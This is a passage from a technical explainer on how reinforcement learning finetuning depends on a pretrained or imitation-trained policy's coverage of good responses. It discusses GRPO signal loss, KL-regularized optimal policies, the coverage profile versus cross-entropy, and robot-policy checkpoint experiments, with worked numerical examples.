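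### When coverage is not enough

An exact copy of the demonstrator has the best possible coverage, γ = 1, but finetuning it can still fail. If the operator never grips from above and no other movement works, the copy never succeeds either. The copy also practically never succeeds if the task requires a long series of choices that the demonstrator rarely gets right together.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, show how much the number of attempts that need scoring depends on when the reward arrives. They consider responses of N tokens, with k options per token and only one correct sequence. If the reward comes at the end, the number grows like 1/α, where α is the base model's probability of producing the whole correct sequence. For a model that does no better than guessing, α is 1/k^N. If the learner can check each token, the number grows only in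 proportion to N · k. With ten options and six tokens, and leaving out other factors, a guessing model needs a million checks if the reward comes at the end and 60 if each token can be checked.

Covering each correct step is therefore enough when every step gets feedback, but when the reward comes only at the end, the policy must cover the complete sequence. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no algorithm can avoid this requirement in the worst case, using a simplified model with fixed features where only the final layer is trained. Demonstrator action coverage applies to individual steps, so it doesn't guarantee coverage of the complete sequence.

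Policies with similar coverage can also differ in how easily RL corrects their mistakes. *From Prior to Pro* (2026) proposes that a cloned robot policy is easy to finetune if it gives good actions a fair amount of probability and its bad actions are concentrated in a few recurring patterns, which a small correction can reliably fix. Sun and colleagues warn that pass@k at large k doesn't always predict which checkpoint will do best after RL, because that also depends on the finetuning method.

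RL can fail to reinforce the best responses even when the base model has good coverage of them. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a task in which the base model finds an optimal response in at most six samples on average. Best-of-N would solve this task, since 20 samples would include an optimal response about 97% of the time. But the basic policy-gradient method can push the probability of an optimal response close to zero while the average reward keeps rising. It then needs an exponentially large number of steps to recover.

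Finetuning can raise the average reward while making the best response less likely. Suppose three responses earn 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.17, 0.70 and 0.13, so the average reward is 0.80. If the policy stores one adjustable score per response and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, the update to each score is proportional to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The three updates are +0.034, +0.070 and −0.104. A response gains probability only if its update exceeds the probability-weighted mean of the updates, which is about +0.041. The best response's update is below that mean, so it becomes less likely, while the response that earns 0.9 becomes more likely.

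The collapse happens even if the learner knows the exact gradient, so more rollouts per update would not prevent it. A KL penalty that ties the policy to the base model does not solve the problem either. Huang and colleagues show that a penalty weak enough to permit a nearly optimal policy is too weak to stop the collapse. They instead keep the penalty strong and repeatedly reset its reference to the latest policy, so that each stage makes a small, safe improvement.

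With these resets, the number of samples and update steps grows only polynomially with the average number of attempts the base model needs to find an optimal response. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open what property of a pretrained policy would be sufficient for efficient finetuning, and this result gives a partial answer. The guarantee holds for policies built on fixed features when the rewards are linear in those features. It also requires coverage of optimal responses, which a policy cannot get by copying a demonstrator who never produces them.

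## How rare can a good action be before finetuning stops finding it?

A neural policy rarely gives an action exactly zero probability, so the number of rollouts in a training run is usually what limits finetuning. In a few hundred thousand rollouts, a one-in-a-thousand action will appear many times, but a one-in-a-billion action almost certainly won't appear at all. For probabilities in between, whether finetuning finds the action depends on how training uses failed rollouts and on whether success at one task makes success at another more likely.

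### Groups in which every rollout fails

When every rollout in a GRPO group fails, the rewards contribute nothing to the update. A KL penalty, if the objective includes one, still applies, but it only pulls the policy back toward the reference. The chance that a group of G rollouts contains at least one success is the policy's pass@G, which falls quickly as successes become rarer.

| Success rate per rollout | Groups of 16 with a success | Groups of 512 with a success |
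|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 40% |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 5% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 0.05% |

At a success rate of one in a million, only one group of 16 in 62,500 contains a success.

Groups in which every rollout succeeds also give no training signal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) puts the share of groups without a signal at 44% for groups of eight, and *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports 69% for groups of four in one training run. A model that always solves half of its prompts and never solves the rest gets no signal from any group, despite its average success rate of 50%.

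A rare success has a large effect when it occurs. As *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) explains, the weight of a correct response is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. A lone success among 16 rollouts gets a weight of √15, or about 3.9, compared with 1 when half the group succeeds. It gets the same weight even if the model reached the correct answer by a lucky guess.

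When every rollout in a group fails, subtracting the group mean leaves no learning signal, so a different baseline can restore it. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* tested methods that judge each rollout against a fixed reference, so they always penalize failed responses. On grade-school math problems with groups of four, one such method reached 73.8% accuracy, while a GRPO variant that subtracts the group mean reached 28.4%. With groups of eight, the gap shrank to 85.8% against 81.7%.

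Penalizing failures moves probability to other responses without showing which of them is right. Suppose training removed failed responses that held 90% of the probability and spread it over the rest in proportion to their existing probabilities. A correct response would rise from one in a million to one in 100,000, still far too rare to be likely to appear in a group of 16. The method therefore helps most when the model already succeeds fairly often, and the paper found the largest gains in moderately weak models above a minimum level of ability.

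*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and the model's relative performance. A weaker model also fails every rollout on more problems, so the correlation doesn't show that these failures caused the poor performance.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

A KL penalty limits how far training should raise a rare response, even for a learner that knows every reward. For a single prompt, the objective is

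Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another brings no gain. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore be the same constant c for every response:

r(y) − β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β = c

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

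where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose one response earns 1, all others earn 0, and the reference policy gives the good response a probability of one in a million. With β = 0.1, the factor exp(1/β) is about 22,000, and the good response's probability rises to about 2%. With β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million and the probability rises to 99.8%. A response that starts with zero probability stays at zero for any β, because the factor only multiplies the starting probability.

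If a good response starts with probability p, the optimal policy gives it more than half the probability once the penalty β falls below about 1/ln(1/p). That threshold is 0.072 for a starting probability of one in a million and 0.036 for one in a trillion, so making the response a million times rarer only halves the threshold.

The formula also preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses that earn the same reward. If a common correct answer starts out 100,000 times more likely than a rare one, it is still 100,000 times more likely in the best policy. Under this objective, RL raises the rare answer's probability relative to the common one only if the rare answer scores higher.

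### A response that never appears

The formula gives the best policy for a learner that knows all the rewards. A real learner has to find them by sampling, and 10,000 samples from the reference policy have only a 1% chance of including the one-in-a-million response. In the other 99% of cases, every score is zero. The data then look the same as if no correct response existed, and the policy that maximizes the objective on those data is the reference policy.

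Lowering β changes what the learner should do with a successful response but doesn't make it more likely to find one. Three million samples would still miss a one-in-a-million response 5% of the time. For a one-in-a-trillion response, the same odds require a million times as many samples, although the required β is only half as large.

### Fewer scores, but not fewer samples

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi constructed a worst case in which a learner must generate many responses if the base model's coverage is poor, even if it scores only a few of them. The learner must do this because it learns a response's features only after a model has produced that response. Their measure of coverage, C, is the largest factor by which the optimal policy π* raises the probability of any response relative to the base model.

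In the one-in-a-million example, C is about 21,600 at β = 0.1 and about 998,000 at β = 0.05. It is smaller under the stronger penalty (β = 0.1) because the best policy then rarely gives the good response. There is also less to gain from finding that response, since the objective can reach at most about 0.002 at β = 0.1, compared with 0.31 at β = 0.05. C depends only on the worst-covered response, whereas the coverage profile measures what share of responses is poorly covered.

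When coverage is poor, some common methods need more scores as well as more computation. Online DPO, which samples pairs of responses from the current policy and learns from their scores, can need a number of scores that grows with C, up to a cap of exp(R/β), where R is the largest reward. XPO deliberately picks informative responses and needs on the order of d²/ε² scores no matter how large C is, where d is the number of features per response and ε is the allowed error.

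The lower bound on generated samples still applies to these methods. Foster and colleagues match it with an algorithm called SpannerSampling, which works in two phases:

1. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model and scores a pair only if the difference between their features is unlike the differences it has already scored. The number of scored pairs stays bounded however many pairs it draws.
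2. It fits a reward model to the scores, then generates new responses from the base model and keeps those with high predicted rewards more often. It scores the responses it keeps and refits the reward model. Where the earlier scores say too little about a response, it ignores the prediction.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee requires d²R²/(β · min(ε, β)) scores, and the number of samples is C · (R²/β²) times the square of the number of scores. With ten features, R = 1, and β and ε both at 0.05, this is 40,000 scores and about 6 × 10^17 samples. These are upper bounds, and the algorithm may need far fewer. The theorem describes how the required scores and samples grow, but it doesn't predict how many a real training run would need.

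Scoring fewer responses also saves relatively little in RLVR when a program checks short answers, because generating the responses takes most of the compute. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe generation as the main bottleneck when RLVR trains models to reason at length. The saving can be large when scoring requires human judgments or long proof checks.

SpannerSampling explores by filtering samples from the base model, not by using a trained policy. Foster and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm that explores only with policies from the trainable set can keep both the number of scores and the computing time manageable in the worst case, even if the base model has good coverage. Improving the training loss alone therefore cannot remove this limit in their setting.

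Exploring one token at a time can reduce the number of samples much further. Over twenty tokens, C can exceed a million even if the best policy never makes any token more than twice as likely as the base model does. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm for which the number of samples depends on the largest ratio for a single token, which is 2 here. It restarts generation from partial responses, as language models allow, and learns from the last token back to the first. The proof assumes that a linear function of the features can describe the value of a partial response. Without such structure, a single reward at the end may give no information about which early tokens were right.

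### Small steps from the current policy

Once a rare response has earned a reward, the training method limits how fast its probability can rise. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an update that fits the policy to a target of the form π_ref · exp(r/β). It proves that, for a small enough step, the new policy's KL divergence from the current policy is essentially no larger than the target's.

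Many recent methods drop the KL penalty, but clipping still keeps their updates small. PPO and GRPO compute the ratio between a token's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio above 1 + ε for good responses or below 1 − ε for bad ones. Zhu and colleagues show that this keeps the KL divergence of a small step on the order of ε². They also observed bounded divergence in a run of DAPO, a GRPO variant without a KL penalty.

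This bound applies to a single step, and many steps can still move the policy far from where it began. If ε = 0.2 and each update raises a response's probability by 20%, the response goes from one in a million to one in ten in 64 updates. Small steps are a minor obstacle for a response that training reinforces every time. But until the response first appears in a rollout, it has no reward of its own to start this growth.

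### Rare answers that become rarer

Training can also make a good response less likely by rewarding a different one. If a common correct answer rises from 50% to 90% and everything else shrinks in proportion, a rare correct answer falls from 1% to 0.2%. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often an update can do this without having seen the rare answer. If μ is the total probability of correct answers and τ is the probability of the rare one, the chance that a group of N rollouts contains both successes and failures but misses the rare answer is

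(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, this chance is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight and 0.6% for groups of 512. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare answer. Groups of eight are common in practice, and here they usually update the policy on other answers alone.

Plyusov and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. Increasing the group size from two to eight improved pass@1 but lowered pass@256 on a math competition and on a test of instruction following. With groups of eight, giving less weight to prompts that the model already solved most of the time raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@256 on math from 64.1% to 70.3%.

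The same loss can affect single words that open up new lines of reasoning. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu et al., 2025) found that standard GRPO gradually suppressed low-probability uses of words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps". A general bonus for randomness made training collapse sooner because it also encouraged irrelevant words. Protecting only the more plausible low-probability tokens gave an average accuracy of 60.17% on five math benchmarks, 2.66 points above the best earlier method tested.

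Larger groups reduce these losses but take more compute per prompt. Liu and colleagues continued training a model that had stalled after 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt, using either 16 or 512 rollouts. Its math score rose from 61.69 to 62.02 after 134 more hours with 16 rollouts, and to 62.85 after 123 hours with 512. The share of samples left after discarding all-correct and all-wrong groups rose from 41% to 62%.

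Liu and colleagues conclude that the earlier plateau came from too little exploration, not from a fundamental limit of RL. The gain of about one point is only modest evidence for this, and on some benchmarks neither group size brought consistent progress. Sampling 32 times as many rollouts per prompt helps find responses that are up to about 32 times rarer, but a one-in-a-million response is still too rare to find.

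### Learning from easier successes

The calculations so far mostly treat the probability of each response as separate from the others. But a neural network shares its parameters across problems, so reinforcing correct answers to easy problems can make a correct answer to a harder one likely enough for finetuning to find.

Suppose a hard problem requires six steps of the same kind, and the model gets each step right with probability 0.1. It solves the whole problem once in a million attempts. It solves an easy problem that requires only one such step 10% of the time, so 81% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. If training on easy problems raises the success rate per step to 0.5, the hard problem's success rate rises about 15,600-fold, to 1 in 64, without any reward on the hard problem, and 22% of its groups now contain a success.

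*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen in a small transformer that must apply a series of operations in the right order. When only the final result is rewarded, RL learns short problems, but the initial gradient is exponentially small for problems beyond a certain length. Training on a mixture of lengths overcomes this if each length is only a moderate multiple of the one before, because the model starts to succeed on longer problems while it is still learning from shorter ones. Large gaps between lengths cause long plateaus followed by sudden jumps.

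The same pattern appeared in models trained to multiply numbers of different lengths. With a gradual range of difficulties, progress spread steadily from short numbers to long ones. With only a few widely spaced difficulties, the longer multiplications showed no progress for long periods, and some never improved. The proof assumes that the model can already perform each operation and only has to learn to combine them, so it does not explain how RL could teach an operation the model lacks.

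Curricula, hints and partial credit can provide such intermediate successes deliberately. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied a family of programming puzzles in a made-up language. Their starting model, a version of Qwen3-4B, failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles. Even after those 12,800 failures, its average success rate could still have been as high as about 0.02%. Ordinary GRPO with 16 rollouts per puzzle made no progress.

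The researchers then trained the model with partial credit for each test case a program passed. This reward soon stopped helping, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. They continued from a checkpoint of this training but rewarded only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then jumped to nearly 100%.

A rough count shows how much the puzzles must have had in common. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, so 450 steps produced 345,600 rollouts, about 466 for each of the 742 training puzzles. A solution with a one-in-a-million chance per rollout would have had a 0.05% chance of appearing for a given puzzle, but a 29% chance of appearing for at least one of them. If a success on one puzzle teaches a method that works for the whole family, the 29% chance is the relevant one. The model had learned such a method,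 since it also solved test puzzles it had not trained on.

Shared parameters do not always help RL find rare correct sequences. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu trained a simple model on 32 kinds of prompts, each with one correct sequence of 128 tokens. After imitation, four of the correct sequences had probabilities below one in a trillion. RL with a reward for the complete sequence improved many of the others but left these four near zero, even after 4,000 updates with 1,024 prompts each. Rewarding each correct token instead raised their average probability.

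About half of that model's parameters affected all prompts, while each of the rest affected almost only one kind of prompt. Success on the easier prompts evidently did not carry over enough for training to reach the four missing sequences. Clay and colleagues' missing movie quote was an even harder case, because their training rewarded only the exact words, which left no easier success to learn from.

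## Does imitation normally reproduce everything the demonstrator does?

Imitation could in principle make a good action so rare that finetuning never finds it, even if the demonstrator takes that action fairly often. Chen and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood training tends to keep most of the behavior in its data common enough for repeated sampling to recover, even when the training loss suggests a poor fit. But the guarantee doesn't cover all of the data, and the part left out can contain the only good action.

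### The coverage profile

Let π_D be the distribution that produced the training data and π̂ the trained model, and treat each whole response y to a prompt x as one action. The coverage profile at scale N is

Cov_N(π_D ‖ π̂) = the probability that π_D(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

where the prompt and response are drawn from the data distribution. It is the share of the data's responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so lower values are better. If Cov_100 is 0.03, then 3% of what the demonstrators would write is at least 100 times less likely under the model.

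N can also be read as a number of attempts. If the model gives a response at least 1/N of its probability in the data, then N samples from the model are about as likely to include it as one sample from the data. Chen and colleagues show that if Cov_N is at most 1/2, the expected reward of best-of-K sampling with K ≥ 2N log(1/ε) is at most Cov_N + ε below that of the data distribution. With Cov_100 = 0.03 and ε = 0.01, about 920 samples per prompt give a success rate at most 4 percentage points below the demonstrators'.

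They also show that poor coverage makes best-of-N fail on some task. Suppose a task rewards only responses that are at least 2N times rarer under the model than under the data distribution. A response drawn from the data distribution is rewarded with probability Cov_2N, but N samples from the model include a rewarded response with at most half that probability. This may not be a task anyone cares about.

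### Why low cross-entropy is a weak guarantee

Developers usually track imitation training by its cross-entropy, the average of −log π̂(y | x) over the data. Subtracting the part that comes from randomness in the data itself leaves the KL divergence from the data to the model, which is the average of log(π_D / π̂). The coverage profile uses the same log ratio, but measures how often it reaches log N. A ratio with a small average cannot be large very often, which gives the bound

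Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

for any N above e, about 2.7.

The bound becomes useless for long responses because KL divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a ten-token response has a divergence of 0.1, and the bound guarantees Cov_N ≤ 0.1 once N reaches about 7.4. A 1,000-token response with the same accuracy per token has a divergence of 10, and the same guarantee requires N ≈ 7 × 10^43, which is more samples than anyone can draw.

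Chen and colleagues construct pairs of distributions for which this conversion from KL to coverage is nearly exact, so a better conversion would not help. They also prove that, even for a model with a single adjustable parameter, the divergence after n training examples can be at least H/(4n) for responses of H tokens, so the growth with length is not just a flaw in the analysis.

Part of the problem is missing mass, meaning responses that the learner could not have known about from its training examples. Suppose a response has probability 0.001 and does not appear among 500 examples, which happens 61% of the time. Maximum likelihood then gives it zero probability unless something else in the model prevents this. The log ratio for that response is then infinite, which makes the KL divergence infinite too. The coverage profile is only 0.001, because it measures how much of the data the model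 misses but not how badly it misses it.

### How maximum likelihood protects coverage

The main theorem shows that coverage can be good even when the KL divergence is enormous. It assumes that the set of candidate models includes one that matches the data distribution exactly, and that training finds the candidate with the highest likelihood on n examples. Let M(α) be the smallest number of representative models such that every candidate's log probabilities are within α of some representative's, on every response. For N ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ, Cov_N is at most a constant times

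(1/log N) · min over ε of [log M(ε)/n + ε] + [log M(c log N) + log(1/δ)]/n

where c is another constant. The first part is the usual statistical cost of choosing among many similar models, divided by log N, so it shrinks when more samples are available. The second part includes the missing mass. It counts only models that differ greatly, because at N = 1,000 two models are effectively the same unless their log probabilities differ by a fixed multiple of 6.9. Neither part contains the sequence length explicitly.

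This is because the log loss heavily penalizes a model for making a response too rare. Suppose a candidate model makes 1% of the data's responses 1,000 times too rare. About 100 of every 10,000 training examples are then affected, and each lowers the log likelihood by log 1,000, or about 6.9, for a total of about 690. To still have the highest likelihood, the candidate would have to make up this loss on the other 9,900 examples. But spreading the freed 1% of probability among them gains only about 0.01 per example, or roughly 100 in total.

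Only luck could make up the remaining deficit of about 590. Any one candidate has at most an e^(−t) chance of gaining an extra t in log likelihood by luck, so it would take about e^590 candidates before one was likely to succeed. The argument holds without an upper limit on the penalty for a missed response. Longer responses can increase that penalty, and so raise the KL divergence, but this only makes the bad candidate less likely to win.

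Sequence length can still matter by affecting the number of candidate models. For simplified language models with d adjustable weights and fixed features, it adds only a logarithmic factor. When d is very large, Chen and colleagues replace the length with a measure of each token's unpredictability, summed over the response. They expect this sum to be small in ordinary text, where most tokens are almost determined by the ones before. But they prove that if every token were highly uncertain, good coverage could require at least as many examples as there are tokens in a response.

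One experiment tested the contrast between coverage and KL divergence by training small transformers to find paths through graphs. The nodes were arranged in 8, 16 or 24 layers between the start and the target. In 94% of the graphs, only one path was valid. In another 5%, half of the layers offered a choice between two nodes, and the data followed a rule too complicated for the model to learn. In the last 1%, the data chose at random among 16 valid paths. After training, the KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, while Cov_16 was about the same for all three lengths.

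A model that found valid paths but guessed at every choice would behave the same way. On the 5% of graphs with the hard rule, it would give the right path a probability of 1/16 with 8 layers and 1/4,096 with 24. These graphs would add 0.05 to Cov_16 in both cases, but their contribution to the KL divergence would triple. Best-of-16 would solve 64% of them with 8 layers and 0.4% with 24. The coverage profile can therefore stay constant while the uncovered tasks become far harder.

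### When cross-entropy improves and coverage gets worse

In another graph experiment, Chen and colleagues found that the KL divergence fell throughout finetuning, while coverage improved at first and then got worse. Every graph had four valid paths. The demonstrated path followed one rule in 90% of the data and the opposite rule in the other 10%. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but the distinction was too hard for the model to learn during finetuning.

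Suppose the model assigns probability only to the two paths these rules give, but cannot determine which rule applies. The table shows the effect of shifting probability toward the path that is right in 90% of cases.

| Probability of the common rule's path | KL | Cov_4 | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0 | 66% | 99.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 82% | 95.7% |

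Cross-entropy is lowest at 0.9, where the model's probabilities match the overall frequencies. By then, the right path for the rarer kind of graph is ten times less likely than in the data. Memorization does not explain the loss of coverage, because the actual model saw fresh examples in every batch. The theorem doesn't rule out this loss, because it assumes that training can find a model matching the data, and here the model never learned which rule applied. In the idealized model, the damage is limited to small N, since coverage is perfect above N = 10. In the experiment, KL divergence and coverage predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage was the better predictor for larger N.

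Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, found a similar conflict in a language model, OLMo-3 7B. They compared ordinary SFT with a version that stops training on examples the model has already learned well, then gave both models the same GRPO training. With one set of coding examples, ordinary SFT had the higher pass@1 on a programming benchmark before GRPO, 53.0% against 51.4%, but the lower pass@16, 74.7% against 78.8%. After GRPO, it had the lower pass@1, 69.6% against 73.5%. With two other sets of coding examples, ordinary SFT also had the higher pass@1 before GRPO and the lower pass@1 afterward.

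Cross-entropy loss is still a useful guide when models differ greatly in size or training data. According to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the literature supports loss as a predictor of later performance, but researchers have found models with identical loss and different accuracy. Similar models are harder to compare. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) compares 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model trained with different data or objectives. Perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy per token, was a misleading guide to which variants would do better after supervised fine-tuning, and other measures more than halved the error rate. Supervised fine-tuning is further imitation, so this result shows that cross-entropy can mislead but not that coverage would predict better.

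### Training and choosing models for coverage

The main theorem assumes that training finds the most likely model, but real training takes many small steps. Chen and colleagues analyze plain stochastic gradient descent with one update per response and one pass through the data. For a simplified language model, they prove that after T responses of H tokens, Cov_N can still be at least a constant times H/(T log N), up to a maximum set by the same constant. In such a case, doubling the length of the responses doubles the number of responses needed for the same coverage.

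This happens because prompts can produce updates of different sizes. On some prompts, the gradient grows with the length of the response, and training diverges unless the steps are small. On others, the gradient is so small that these small steps make very slow progress.

Their proposed fix, gradient normalization, averages the gradient over a batch of responses and divides it by its norm plus a small constant. This limits how far any batch can move the model, so the step size can be large enough for the slower prompts. They prove that this removes the explicit dependence on sequence length. They suspect, but have not proved, that Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, has a similar advantage. Their graph models were trained with Adam and still lost coverage of the rarer rule, so well-scaled updates do not always prevent loss of coverage.

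Another remedy is to choose a different checkpoint, or saved version of the model. Nobody can compute the coverage profile directly, because this would require the data's exact probabilities, so Chen and colleagues compare the checkpoints with one another in a tournament. For each checkpoint and each rival, they measure the share of held-out examples to which the rival gives at least N times the probability that the checkpoint does. They select the checkpoint whose largest share against any rival is smallest.

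The two-rule example shows how choosing a checkpoint by tournament differs from choosing by cross-entropy. Suppose one checkpoint gives the two paths equal probability, another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and N = 4. On the 10% of graphs that follow the rarer rule, the balanced checkpoint gives the right path five times the probability that the other checkpoint does, which is above N. On the remaining 90%, the other checkpoint gives the right path only 1.8 times the probability, which is below N. The tournament therefore picks the balanced checkpoint, while cross-entropy picks the other one. In the actual experiment, the checkpoints chosen by tournament had better pass@N than those with the lowest KL divergence.

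The guarantee for the tournament is looser than this example suggests. With N = 10,000, it ensures only that the winner's coverage at a scale of one million is at most a constant times the sum of 0.01, a sampling error, and the best candidate's coverage at a scale of 100. The tournament also cannot restore behavior that every checkpoint has lost.

### Coverage of the data and coverage of the task

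The three-action example satisfies this theory's guarantee even though finetuning fails. The operator uses each of the two grips 2% of the time, and a clone that always pushes misses both, so Cov_N is 0.04 for every N ≥ 2. That looks like good coverage. Best-of-N should therefore do at most about 0.04 worse than the operator, and it does 0.02 worse.

The clone has the worst possible coverage of the task. Compared with a policy that always uses the grip that works, its Cov_N is 1 for every N, because it never does anything that policy would do. The clone also lacks demonstrator action coverage. Huang and colleagues measure coverage as the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of an optimal response, which is infinite for the clone.

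Demonstrator action coverage is a stricter condition than a small Cov_N because it must hold for every action in every state. If a policy has it with parameter γ over H steps, its Cov_N is zero for every N above 1/γ^H. A small Cov_N doesn't guarantee demonstrator action coverage, since an average can be small even if some actions are missing.

Chen and colleagues connect the two kinds of coverage with a chain rule. Let π_T be a policy that does well on the task. Then, for any M and N of at least 2,

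Cov_MN(π_T ‖ π̂) ≤ M · Cov_N(π_D ‖ π̂) + Cov_M(π_T ‖ π_D)

The last term measures how much of the task policy's behavior is missing or very rare in the data. Suppose a response in the data is correct with probability s on every prompt, and π_T produces only the correct responses, in the same proportions. Each correct response is then 1/s times as likely under π_T as in the data. If M is just above 1/s, the last term is zero and the task's coverage error is at most about 1/s times the data's. With s = 10%, a data error of 0.001 becomes a task error of at most about 0.01. In the can example, s is 2% and the data error is 0.04, so the bound on the task error is 2, which guarantees nothing because the error is a probability and can't exceed 1.

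The theory therefore assumes that the data already include good responses at a reasonable rate, such as the 10% Chen and colleagues use as an illustration. A high average success rate is not enough. In the earlier variant, where the can is wedged against a wall in 5% of episodes, the operator still succeeds 95.1% of the time. A clone that never grips the wedged can has a coverage error of only 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, even though gripping it is the only way to improve on the 5% of episodes where the clone fails.

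Wagenmaker and colleagues consider the two theories complementary and note that cloning can fail to provide meaningful coverage, especially when demonstrations are few. They add that gradient normalization would not solve the problem in their setting. If no recording shows a grip, no gradient makes gripping more likely than other unseen actions, however training scales the gradients. The two theories imply roughly the same data requirement. At best, the data's coverage error falls in proportion to 1/n, so the chain rule becomes informative only when n is well above 1/s. Seeing an action of probability s at least a few times takes roughly the same number of demonstrations.

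When only complete success earns a reward, RL depends on the model's coverage of the task. In the movie-quote experiments by Clay and colleagues, RL raised Qwen3-1.7B's rate of producing the quote from 0.48% to 10.0%, but Qwen2-1.5B's only from 0.31% to 0.71%. When the researchers first finetuned both models on the quote, RL brought both above 92%. The models' coverage of text in general could hardly have predicted such a difference.

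The coverage profile can also understate how well a model does on a task, because it treats every wording of a response as a separate action. Suppose the data contain 1,000 equally common derivations of the same correct answer, and the model always writes the same one. It misses 99.9% of the data's responses but gets the answer right every time. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest measuring coverage of final answers when the derivation doesn't matter. Coverage of final answers is never worse than coverage of whole responses and can be much better, since the model may also reach the answer through a derivation that isn't in the data.

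## Can longer imitation training leave a policy harder to improve?

In Chen and colleagues' graph experiment, a model kept fitting its data better, but on some graphs it became less likely to take the path it needed. Experiments on robots and language models have found a similar pattern. With longer imitation training, success on a single attempt holds steady or rises slightly, but later training improves the policy less.

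Longer imitation training could make a policy harder to improve for two reasons. The policy may lose coverage, so that its rollouts include fewer successes on hard problems and RL has less to reinforce. Or the network may lose trainability, so that the same scored rollouts improve it less than they would have earlier. These problems need different remedies, because a wider range of attempts makes up for lost coverage but does not restore trainability.

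### Robot policies that succeed more often in fewer situations

Sun and colleagues measured pass@k throughout imitation training. They trained a separate policy for each of five simulated manipulation tasks from the MimicGen collection, using camera images from 200 demonstrations per task. These are diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a short sequence of movements in several denoising steps. Different noise gives different movements, so repeated attempts from the same position can have different outcomes. The researchers also trained the large robot model π0.5 on 65 simulated kitchen tasks from RoboCasa, with 100 demonstrations per task.

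In both settings, pass@k peaked earlier in training for larger k. Between epochs 400 and 800 (an epoch is one pass through the demonstrations), pass@1 on a three-piece assembly task rose from 29.9% to 32.8%, while pass@10 fell from 63.9% to 59.1%.

The reason is the shape of the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − q)^k, where q is the chance of success from a given starting position. For k above 1, this function is concave, so it rises steeply when q is small and flattens as q grows. Its slope is k(1 − q)^(k−1). With k = 10, an extra percentage point of success therefore adds about 8 points to pass@10 at a very hard position (q = 0.02) and almost nothing at an easy one (q = 0.9).

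A made-up policy with one easy and one hard starting position shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions.

| Checkpoint | q, easy position | q, hard position | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.6 | 0.2 | 40% | 95% |
| Later | 0.9 | 0.02 | 46% | 59% |

Sun and colleagues observed this kind of split on Threading, the precise insertion task. They ran every checkpoint 32 times from each of 500 starting positions. The share of positions with no successes fell early in training, then rose again later while the share with many successes also grew.

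### Further training from earlier and later checkpoints

To see whether the lost coverage matters, Sun and colleagues compared the final checkpoint of each run with an earlier one that had similar pass@1 but higher pass@k at large k. In one test, they collected the same number of rollouts from each checkpoint, added the successful ones to the original demonstrations, and trained a new policy on each enlarged dataset.

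| Task | Checkpoint that produced the rollouts | pass@1 of the new policy | pass@32 of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threading | Earlier | 0.371 | 0.886 |
| Threading | Final | 0.321 | 0.812 |
| Mug Cleanup | Earlier | 0.558 | 0.914 |
| Mug Cleanup | Final | 0.502 | 0.866 |

This is good evidence of lost coverage, because training started over each time and only the added rollouts differed. The two checkpoints have similar pass@1, so they produce similar numbers of successes, but the final checkpoint's successes come from fewer starting positions.

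In another test, the researchers trained a Q-function for each checkpoint on all of its rollouts, including failures. Both Q-functions then ranked the same eight candidate actions in situations outside the training data. To find out which actions were better, the researchers ran the simulator 16 times after each one. On Mug Cleanup, the Q-function trained on the earlier checkpoint's rollouts ordered pairs of actions correctly 58.9% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the later checkpoint's. On Threading, the figures were 53.4% and 52.1%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing, so this result adds little.

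The RL experiments mostly used the method from *From Prior to Pro*, which freezes the cloned policy and trains a small second network to correct its actions. On all five tasks, RL from the earlier checkpoint reached a higher success rate than RL from the final one after the same number of attempts. Lost trainability cannot explain this difference either, because the cloned policy is frozen, so the final checkpoint's actions must have been a worse starting point for correction.

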